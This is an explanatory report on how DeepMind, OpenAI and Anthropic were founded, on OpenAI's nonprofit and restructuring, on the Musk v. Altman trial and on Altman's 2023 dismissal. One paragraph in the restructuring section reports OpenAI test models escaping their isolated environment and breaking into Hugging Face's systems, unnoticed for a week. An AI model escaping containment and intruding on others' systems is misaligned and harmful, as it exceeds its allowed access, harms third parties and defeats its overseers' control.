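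The best objection from the time came from Hoffman (2017), who argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if the sum didn't matter much to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted something other than money. The obvious candidate was endorsement, since the grant presented OpenAI to the world as a safety project. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

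OpenAI's supposed $1 billion in launch commitments made Hoffman's premise look plausible in 2017, but the donors gave far less. Musk had pushed for the $1 billion figure because $100 million would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI later said that its nonprofit had raised under $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, which makes $30 million a substantial sum. Even so, a commenter in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalls Altman's attitude as "we'd love to have you. no worries if not." This supports Hoffman on one point, because a funder has little bargaining power when the recipient is happy to do without it.

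The same commenter defended the grant by arguing that it did not bring OpenAI into existence, which is true, since the lab was already more than a year old. The commenter added that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" on the board and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them, though it was hard to establish what difference this made. Karnofsky later gave a similar reason for wanting the seat, saying he wanted to help with governance at a crucial early time. He also accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, other things being equal.

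Some evidence from 2017 suggests that he tried to use the position. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a message from Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI adviser close to Musk, written while the founders were fighting over who would control a for-profit OpenAI. Altman had told her that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman had suggested $100 million. This is hearsay, but Zilis wrote it down at the time and had no obvious reason to invent it. Karnofsky made no firm commitment, and OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019.

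### Anthropic

Safety-minded staff from OpenAI founded Anthropic. One of them, Dario Amodei, had led the work on GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020. He and the other founders had left OpenAI by the start of 2021, and Metz and colleagues put the whole group at about 15 engineers and scientists.

Nearly everything known about why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI comes from people's recollections. Several former employees told Nolan that the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Altman and Amodei played a part. Five people told Metz and colleagues that Amodei and others were unhappy with the commercial turn that came with Microsoft's investment. They said the group first went to the board to try to push Altman out, and left when that failed.

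It may be impossible to separate the safety motive from the personal one. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of a book about OpenAI, Hao (2025) reports that Amodei objected to Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal and to his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, so that they discovered the truth too late. At most companies these would be complaints about a difficult boss, but Amodei thought Altman might one day control a technology that could devastate civilisation, so for him they were also safety problems. People are also quicker to see danger in someone they already dislike, and the founders themselves may not have known whether the dislike or the safety concern came first.

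Safety concerns explain why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, but they don't by themselves explain why they started another frontier lab. Christiano left at around the same time and founded the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that did not set out to compete with OpenAI. Anthropic's founders must also have believed that safety needed a company at the frontier, wanted to run one, or both.

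People close to effective altruism funded Anthropic's first two years. According to Semafor, Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard Amodei was leaving, then led a first investment round of $124 million. Moskovitz also took part. Instead of joining the board, Tallinn argued for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the team from the cryptocurrency firms FTX and Alameda Research led the second round, in 2022, which was far larger. Their founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he had gone into business to give his fortune away, after the philosopher William MacAskill persuaded him that this would do more good than an academic career.

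The size of these rounds and who led them are documented, but the investors' motives are less certain, since an investor who fears AI also profits if the company succeeds. Bankman-Fried's account of his motives deserves particularly little trust, because FTX collapsed in November 2022 and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

Tallinn's account is more credible because it includes his doubts. He told Semafor that he had been of two minds. He thought it was great to have a safety-focused lab, but "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed everyone up. In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest $4 billion in Anthropic and Google $2 billion, together about fifty times what Tallinn's round had raised. His money had kept the company going until the money that "doesn't care" arrived, rather than displacing it. By April of that year he had already concluded that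 "Plan A failed", though he still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab he had seen.

### From "this is dangerous" to "we should build it first"

The founders of all three labs moved from fear of AI to building it, and did so by similar reasoning. Altman's email of May 2015 is the clearest document of it. For DeepMind there is mostly recollection: Metz and colleagues report that its founders thought their understanding of the risks made them uniquely fit to protect the world. For Anthropic the argument is partly an inference from what its founders did, and "first" means staying at the frontier more than winning outright. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

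1. Somebody will build very capable AI soon, whatever the worried people do.
2. It matters a great deal who builds it first.
3. We would be more careful with it than the likely alternative, and would stay so under pressure.
4. We have a real chance of getting there first, or of being close enough to influence whoever does.
5. By joining the race we won't speed it up so much that we cancel the benefit.

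A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the last premise. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if another lab gets there first, and *c* the lower chance if the careful lab does. Let *p* be the chance that the careful lab wins, and *h* the risk that it adds for everyone by making the race faster. Joining makes the world safer only if

h < p × (r − c)

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the rival wins and 10% if the careful lab wins, and that the careful lab has a 30% chance of winning. The right-hand side is three percentage points. If the extra haste adds four points, the careful founders have made a catastrophe more likely, even though their lab is half as risky as the rival. Nobody can measure any of these numbers. The founders have to estimate *r* − *c* themselves, which means judging how much safer they are than their competitors. The formula also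 leaves out any influence the lab has on rivals' safety practices, which could make joining worthwhile even if the lab never wins.

People objected to most of these premises at the time, including some inside the labs. In 2011 Legg himself warned of "some kind of arms race" if large companies or governments began to panic in secret. He went ahead anyway, partly because he thought any abstract analysis of a powerful AI system's safety would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of how the system would work. That is a good reason to build weak systems and study them, but a much less convincing reason to be first to build a powerful one.

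Hassabis wanted to avoid the race by having only one project. In a history of DeepMind quoted in *Book review*, Sebastian Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that a single effort offered the best chance of safe AI. He imagined gathering an elite group of scientists at a secluded research centre. Mallaby writes that OpenAI's founding ended his hope of a single project, and that Hassabis also felt betrayed because Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans at a safety meeting shortly before backing a rival.

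OpenAI's founders objected that a single project would put one person in charge. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever raised the same objection to Musk, telling him that his terms would create "a structure where you could become a dictator", according to Transformer. They had accepted the case for a more trustworthy builder than Hassabis, but within two years they doubted whether Musk was one. In the same email they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

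The fourth premise pushes a careful lab to behave like a careless one, because a lab can be cautious only if it has a lead. In July 2017 Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI". The list, as it appears in OpenAI's collection, was the best results every year, many more chips, more staff and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". Amodei later argued that OpenAI should enlarge its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that it could use its lead to make them safe. Some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach. In January 2020 his group published its scaling laws, which describe how a model improves with more data, computing power and size. Competitors could use them to decide where to spend their money, so publishing them is hard to reconcile with a plan that depended on staying ahead.

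The first premise also becomes truer each time someone acts on it, because each new lab is another rival that later founders can call less trustworthy. Google's purchase of DeepMind gave Altman a reason to start OpenAI, and OpenAI's conduct gave Amodei's group a reason to start Anthropic. It is harder to say whether any of these labs would have arisen anyway. But the argument sets no limit on how many labs should be started, since the founders of the next one can always believe that they would be more careful than the existing labs.

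## Who controls OpenAI: from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's founders argued that they would be more careful than Google. As a check on themselves, they put the lab inside a nonprofit whose board could overrule whoever ran it. OpenAI has restructured twice since then, both times to raise more money.

### The nonprofit board and the Charter

An ordinary company's directors answer to its shareholders. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its mission and to the people it exists to benefit. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which makes everyone a beneficiary. Since humanity can't represent itself legally, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, acts on its behalf, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Until 2019 the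 nonprofit ran the lab directly, and its board could block a release, refuse a partnership or dismiss the chief executive.

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter declaring that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and said it would consider its mission fulfilled even if someone else built AGI with its help. So it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

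OpenAI's Charter promises that the company will stop competing with a rival that is careful enough and close enough to building AGI first, a promise few companies make. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival meets those conditions, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements". The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, so an executive could cite it to justify either racing or stopping.

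The promise isn't legally binding either, because it isn't in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain is a campaign by lawyers and a former OpenAI employee. OpenAI left the promise out of a new set of principles in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside. But the Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website that September. By then Altman expected to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). If he was right, any lab with comparable models was probably inside the two-year window too, and OpenAI could avoid its promise only by judging that no such lab was careful enough or that none would reach AGI first.

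### The 2017 negotiations

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided that donations would not pay for AGI. In June Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest competitive cluster of chips was now 10 to 100 times larger. In July he wanted to expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 and guessed that AGI would ultimately need up to $10 billion of hardware.

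The billions were a forecast. Sutskever estimated that the 5,000 chips would cost no more than about $18 million over the next year. That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money wouldn't make it move faster. If anything, the forecast was too low. In 2025 OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025).

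After a meeting on 13 July, Brockman reported that Musk thought the nonprofit had been the right structure early on but might not be now, and added that he and Sutskever agreed. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk wrote, "This is the triggering event," and called for the next step.

They fell out over who would control the new company. On 4 September Shivon Zilis, an adviser close to Musk, wrote that he sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50–60% of the shares. Nine days later Musk proposed to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats between them. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". As the board grew to 16, his influence would fall to 25%, which he called his minimum comfort level.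 These messages come from a collection that OpenAI published in its own defence in December 2024.

Musk's terms make the second half of that sentence doubtful. Adding a director would have required all but one of the existing directors to agree, so any two of his four appointees could have kept the board at seven and preserved his control.

OpenAI adds that Musk said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that he talked about his children controlling AGI. Both claims are OpenAI's recollection, and the call notes it has published don't include them.

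On 15 September Musk had a public benefit corporation registered, called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. Five days later Brockman and Sutskever warned him by email that he could become a dictator, and pointed out that he insisted on being chief executive while saying he hated the job. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power over him. They disagreed, because once a company was on track to build AGI, it would matter more than anyone who might quit. They also admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and had neglected the question of control because their own equity seemed good enough.

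Musk answered within ten minutes that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "a fool who is essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

Musk testified at the 2026 trial that his co-founders had broken an agreement because they wanted as many of the shares as possible for themselves, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says they turned him down because one man's control over AGI would have violated the mission. The September email partly supports each side. The co-founders who wrote it admitted that money had influenced them. Refusing Musk let them keep control of the lab, but it also risked losing a donor who, by his own account, had supplied 70% of the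 cash.

### Brockman's private notes

Musk's lawyers relied heavily on Brockman's notes from 6 November 2017. After breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit with a public purpose. He predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit without him. He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, and called doing so "pretty morally bankrupt".

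Musk reads these lines as a confession. OpenAI replies that Brockman was deciding whether to accept a demand from Musk, who wanted the others to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to poach staff. OpenAI says they never accepted, because promising this and then setting up a for-profit would have been deceptive. It adds that Musk and his staff already knew what the others preferred. In the same entry, Brockman ranked a well-funded nonprofit second, behind a for-profit "w/ appropriate control structure" and ahead of quitting.

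OpenAI has the better explanation of the line about lying, since a man who refuses to make a promise because he might break it is taking honesty seriously. Its explanation of "steal" is weaker, because the founders did create a for-profit without Musk sixteen months later. By then, however, he had left the board after failing to persuade them to merge with Tesla, and had told them to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI says that it sent him the announcement in advance, that he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the new company, and that he turned down shares.

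Brockman had a financial motive too. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" he wrote in his journal in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). He testified that his stake in OpenAI is now worth almost $30 billion, and Musk's lawyer asked why he hadn't donated most of it to the nonprofit. The journal entry is good evidence that he wanted to be very rich, because he wrote it for himself, but it is weaker evidence that money mattered more to him than the mission. In a January 2018 email, he was still urging Musk that OpenAI should try its best to "remain a non-profit", though Musk was a donor who had asked for this.

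### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a partnership, OpenAI LP, and moved most of its staff into it. The nonprofit ran the partnership as its general partner, while investors and employees became limited partners, who shared in the profits without controlling it. According to the announcement (OpenAI, 2019), all limited partners had to agree that the partnership's duty to the Charter came first, even if it cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own shares in the profits, and those who did could not vote where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

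The cap limited each investor's returns. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invests $10 million reaches the cap after $1 billion in returns. If that investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

The cap mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, which its founders thought would happen if it built AGI. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also gave a safety reason for the cap, which is that it weakens investors' incentive to push for releasing something catastrophically dangerous. A 100-fold cap weakens that incentive very little until returns are already enormous. Later investors negotiated lower caps, and in 2021 Altman said the multiple was in "single digits", according to *Info on OpenAI's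 "profit cap"*. OpenAI never published the full terms.

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology, but the nonprofit kept AGI out of the deal. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license even its pre-AGI technology. On paper, the nonprofit's board was strong because it could refuse to sell the company's most valuable product. But three of its eight members worked for OpenAI, and the charitable foundation of a fourth, Reid Hoffman, had invested in the company.

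### The 2025 restructuring

By 2024, OpenAI's structure had begun to deter investors the company needed. SoftBank made part of a $40 billion investment conditional on a change of structure, according to *The OpenAI governance transition*. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in health care, education and science. In May 2025, OpenAI backed down and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring under a revised plan on 28 October. The table is based on Not For Private Gain's comparison.

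| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 proposal | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What directors put first** | The mission | At best, a balance of mission and shareholders' interests | The mission alone on safety and security; a balance on the rest |
| **The nonprofit's power** | Full control of management | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints and can remove directors; can halt releases |
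| **The nonprofit's money** | About 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26% of the equity, plus a warrant |
| **Who governs AGI** | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |

The warrant entitles the nonprofit to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards the nonprofit for favouring speed, when its job is to stop dangerous releases.

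A simple calculation shows what the nonprofit gave up along with the caps. Let *V* be everything OpenAI ever pays its owners and *C* the most that the caps allowed investors and employees to take. Leaving aside the warrant, the old 2% stake and any dilution, the nonprofit would have received *V* − *C* under the old rules, once *V* exceeded *C*, and now gets 0.26 × *V*. The old rules were better for it only if

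V > C ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 × C

Suppose *C* was $1 trillion. If OpenAI pays out $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit gets $312 billion under the new structure, instead of $200 billion under the old one. If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion. The restructuring therefore gives the nonprofit more money in ordinary futures, but much less if AGI produces unprecedented wealth, which is the future it was founded for. The nonprofit can also spend its money sooner.

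### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. They agreed not to object in return for conditions, which the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists in full.

- **Control of the board:** the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove the company's directors rests on a special class of stock, Class N.
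- **Safety decisions:** on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- **The Safety and Security Committee:** this committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but not sit on that board.
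- **Separate directors:** within a year, one more of the nonprofit's directors must stay off the company's board.
- **The mission and Charter:** the company adopts the nonprofit's mission and publishes the Charter.
- **Outside scrutiny:** the company reports publicly on its progress every year, and the nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or of mission.

The rule on safety decisions is the most valuable, because it removes the usual excuse that directors owe shareholders a return. But it covers only those decisions, so directors may still weigh profits against the mission when they decide how to lobby, for example. Much also depends on what counts as "safety and security", and OpenAI hasn't published the contract that sets out the committee's powers. The wording of the mission matters too, and the conditions refer to the wording in the certificate of incorporation.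 *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) found that the nonprofit had dropped every mention of safety from the version it filed in 2024, but that edit doesn't release the directors from anything.

Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit would choose the replacements, but shareholders could still remove a director for putting the mission first too often.

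The overlap between the two boards is a bigger problem. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the nonprofit's directors as largely deferring to Altman. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory because there is no evidence" of it ever imposing its values on the business. That goes too far, because the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, if only for five days. Kolter has since testified that his committee twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more data held up others. He said nobody resisted. Outsiders can't tell whether the delays hurt OpenAI without knowing which models were delayed and for how long.

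In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. About 700 AI agents were involved, and OpenAI took a week to realise that they were its own. Not For Private Gain rates the company "potentially noncompliant" with the rule on safety decisions, partly for this reason. The incident is clear evidence of bad monitoring, but it doesn't show that directors put profit first. A stronger complaint is that the committee consists of part-time directors and has no publicly known dedicated staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", although the purpose of the conditions was to make the nonprofit more than that.

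The OpenAI Foundation has since announced that Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, would join its board and the safety committee. He is the second director appointed without a vote on the company's board. He has an unusually strong technical background for the job and no need to please the company's shareholders. But he can't settle alone whether the nonprofit's special powers will survive the planned share sale. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that they would.

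### How much the campaigners changed

The campaigners can claim some credit for these conditions, but it is hard to say how much. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review in October 2024 after reading news of the plan. Not For Private Gain published its first open letter in April 2025, so it did not prompt her review. When OpenAI changed course on 5 May, the Delaware Department of Justice credited "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta. Elected officials have an interest in claiming credit, but these two also had the power to sue.

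OpenAI's managers had their own reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that they were considering giving it special voting rights to defend against a hostile takeover by Musk. A friendly nonprofit that appoints every director protects a chief executive from outside shareholders whether or not it cares about safety.

Takeover defence gave OpenAI no reason to bar directors from considering profits in safety decisions, to keep Kolter off the company's board or to readopt a promise to help a rival, so those terms are the best evidence that outside pressure worked. Several addressed objections that the campaigners had raised in a second letter on 12 May, after OpenAI had conceded nonprofit control. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The campaigners probably influenced the details more than the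 decision to intervene. They failed to keep the profit caps or the nonprofit's right to govern AGI, and they still regard the outcome as contrary to OpenAI's mission.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk sued in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had diverted assets given for a charitable purpose to other uses, and of unjustly enriching themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He told the jurors, "It's not OK to steal a charity," according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

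Musk had given OpenAI $38 million. Bloomberg put the damages he sought at up to $134 billion, while Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) put them at up to $150 billion. The money would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit, not to Musk. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the restructuring, which would have greatly helped his own AI company.

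Musk's lawyers argued that the founders had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" since 2019 by moving its staff and intellectual property into the business, and that OpenAI abandoned its commitments to safety and openness after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations came without conditions, so there was no trust to enforce. They also said that he had backed a for-profit himself and was trying to hurt a competitor. Under questioning, Musk agreed that being for-profit creates "some safety risk" and that xAI has the same problem. He said he objected to turning a charity into a business.

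The jury based its verdict on timing and did not have to choose between these arguments. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had known of the conduct he complained about for more than three years before he sued. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk called the ruling "a free license to loot charities" for anyone who can hide the looting for a few years, and said he would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

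Neither the verdict nor the attorneys general settled whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed their charity. The attorneys general only agreed not to object to the new structure. California's attorney general "expressly reserves all rights and waives none" in the agreement with OpenAI, so he has kept the option of bringing a case himself.

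## The removal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The episode is the clearest test so far of whether a board with a duty to a mission can overrule the person running an AI lab.

Most of the detail became public through Musk's lawsuit, in which his lawyers wanted Altman to look dishonest and OpenAI's lawyers wanted the old board to look amateurish.

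### The board and its complaints

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman and Brockman, who ran the company, and Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an Australian academic who had worked at Open Philanthropy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in 2018.

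In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible until several directors left and a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". After those departures, he and the three independent directors held four of the six votes. Four votes would not have been a majority on the eight-member board of 2019.

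Toner testified that "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single act, led to his dismissal (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). She also cited "his manipulation of board processes" and complaints from two of his senior managers (Slashdot, *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*). McCauley said the nonprofit structure could resist investors only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She also said that others at OpenAI were copying his dishonesty.

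The complaint that nobody told the board about ChatGPT's release depends least on anyone's reading of Altman's character. Toner learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little (Robertson and Lopatto, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, said the board "voiced extreme concern" that it hadn't been told (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Zilis has four children with Musk, so she is not neutral, but Toner's account agrees with hers on this point.

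### Sutskever's memo

The independent directors asked Sutskever to put his evidence together. One of them, probably D'Angelo by Sutskever's account, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman.

He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he was worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

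The evidence came overwhelmingly from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever said she had supplied most or all of the screenshots. Some of her material was second-hand. The memo stated that Y Combinator, which Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever didn't check it with Lightcap. Murati also told Sutskever that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman, and he put that in the memo without asking Brockman, who sat on the board with him.

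The memo named several people the directors might want to talk to. Sutskever knew of no discussion among the directors about talking to any of them. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't talked to them himself, Sutskever, who had "fully believed" Murati, said it hadn't occurred to him.

Some of what the memo called lying was closer to telling people what they wanted to hear. In one episode, Altman gave Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting accounts of how the company would be run. In another, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted to run all its research and have Brockman fired, and Altman neither agreed nor refused. An executive could do both out of cowardice rather than cunning, but either way the board can't rely on what he says.

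Sutskever said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and that second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation. He didn't retract the accusations, and when the lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. But his memo mostly passes on Murati's account, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence. Toner and McCauley are better corroboration because, as directors, they also dealt with Altman themselves.

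### The safety review of GPT-4 Turbo

One accusation directly concerned safety. By Murati's account, Altman said the legal department had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip OpenAI's internal safety board. She checked his claim with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer at the time, and Kwon's account didn't match Altman's. According to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*, she then made sure that the safety board reviewed the model anyway.

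Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a stronger claim, that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told people it didn't need one. Molo put this to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer answered that if this was true, no board could accept it, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Murati testified that the review took place, which contradicts the first half of Molo's claim. Sutskever, whose memo included the episode, admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

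That leaves Altman's false statement about a lawyer's opinion. He may have lied, or he may have misunderstood or misremembered a conversation with Kwon. If he lied, the offence was serious even though the review went ahead, because it went ahead only after Murati checked. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related".

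### Altman's replies under oath

Altman's answers were mostly about his character in general. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he said he believed so. He testified that he typically tells the truth but had occasionally lied, and conceded that he had heard people call him deceptive (Daily Journal). When Molo raised McCauley's charge that he had created a "toxic culture of lying", he replied that he hadn't heard her testimony (Futurism). He attributed the conflict with the directors to "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

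Altman's most specific reply was that he doubted the board had given its full reason, since "they asked me to come back the next morning". He is partly supported by a text message he sent Murati that weekend, asking why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". But directors who are losing their company may ask a man they still distrust to return, so the request is weak evidence of why they dismissed him.

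### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. The next day they told Altman in a video meeting, removed Brockman from the board and published a statement saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman resigned in protest. McCauley testified that the directors then heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been an "evil coup".

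By Altman's account, the board asked him back on Saturday. It also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend.

By Sunday, Murati was trying to reinstate Altman, whom she had replaced. The directors refused and said in a statement that their decision was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Murati texted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that she wasn't putting her name to what was apparently this statement. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team.

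At about 2.30 on Monday morning, Altman asked Murati whether things were going well or badly with the board. She said very badly, and that the directors didn't want him in the meeting. Later she told Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were "close to having the board resign". Murati was the first of more than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, listed on a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft.

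Sutskever signed too. He called his reversal a "Hail Mary" and said he believed the company would otherwise be destroyed (Observer). On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Sutskever lost his seat. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor joined as chairman, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a director. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

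### Why the board lost control of the company

The directors could choose the chief executive, but they couldn't make anyone work for that person. Many employees held OpenAI shares, and the company was preparing a tender offer, in which investors would buy shares from staff, so a collapse would have cost them a lot of money. Sutskever's own stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), though he said in his deposition that he hadn't been concerned about losing his equity that weekend. An employee who expected all her colleagues to leave also had good reason to go with them, whatever she thought of Altman or the value of her shares.

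Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's employees made it much easier for them to leave, because they could keep the same boss and colleagues at a company with enormous computing power instead of finding new jobs separately. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI while preparing to hire its staff if necessary. He may well have made no demand, but he didn't need to, because the offer was enough to make the employees' threat to leave believable.

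The letter is weaker evidence of what employees wanted than the number of signatures makes it seem. Signing carried little risk, because employees would not have to leave if the threat worked, and nobody knows how many would have left if it had failed. Refusing was also awkward while hundreds of colleagues were publicly posting hearts in support of Altman.

The board gave employees little reason to take its side. It had a 52-page memo and published none of it. Its Sunday statement added only that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had stopped it from supervising the company. The directors may have kept quiet to protect Murati, since specific examples would have pointed to her as a source. But Murati was also pressing them for a fuller justification, even though much of their evidence had come from her.

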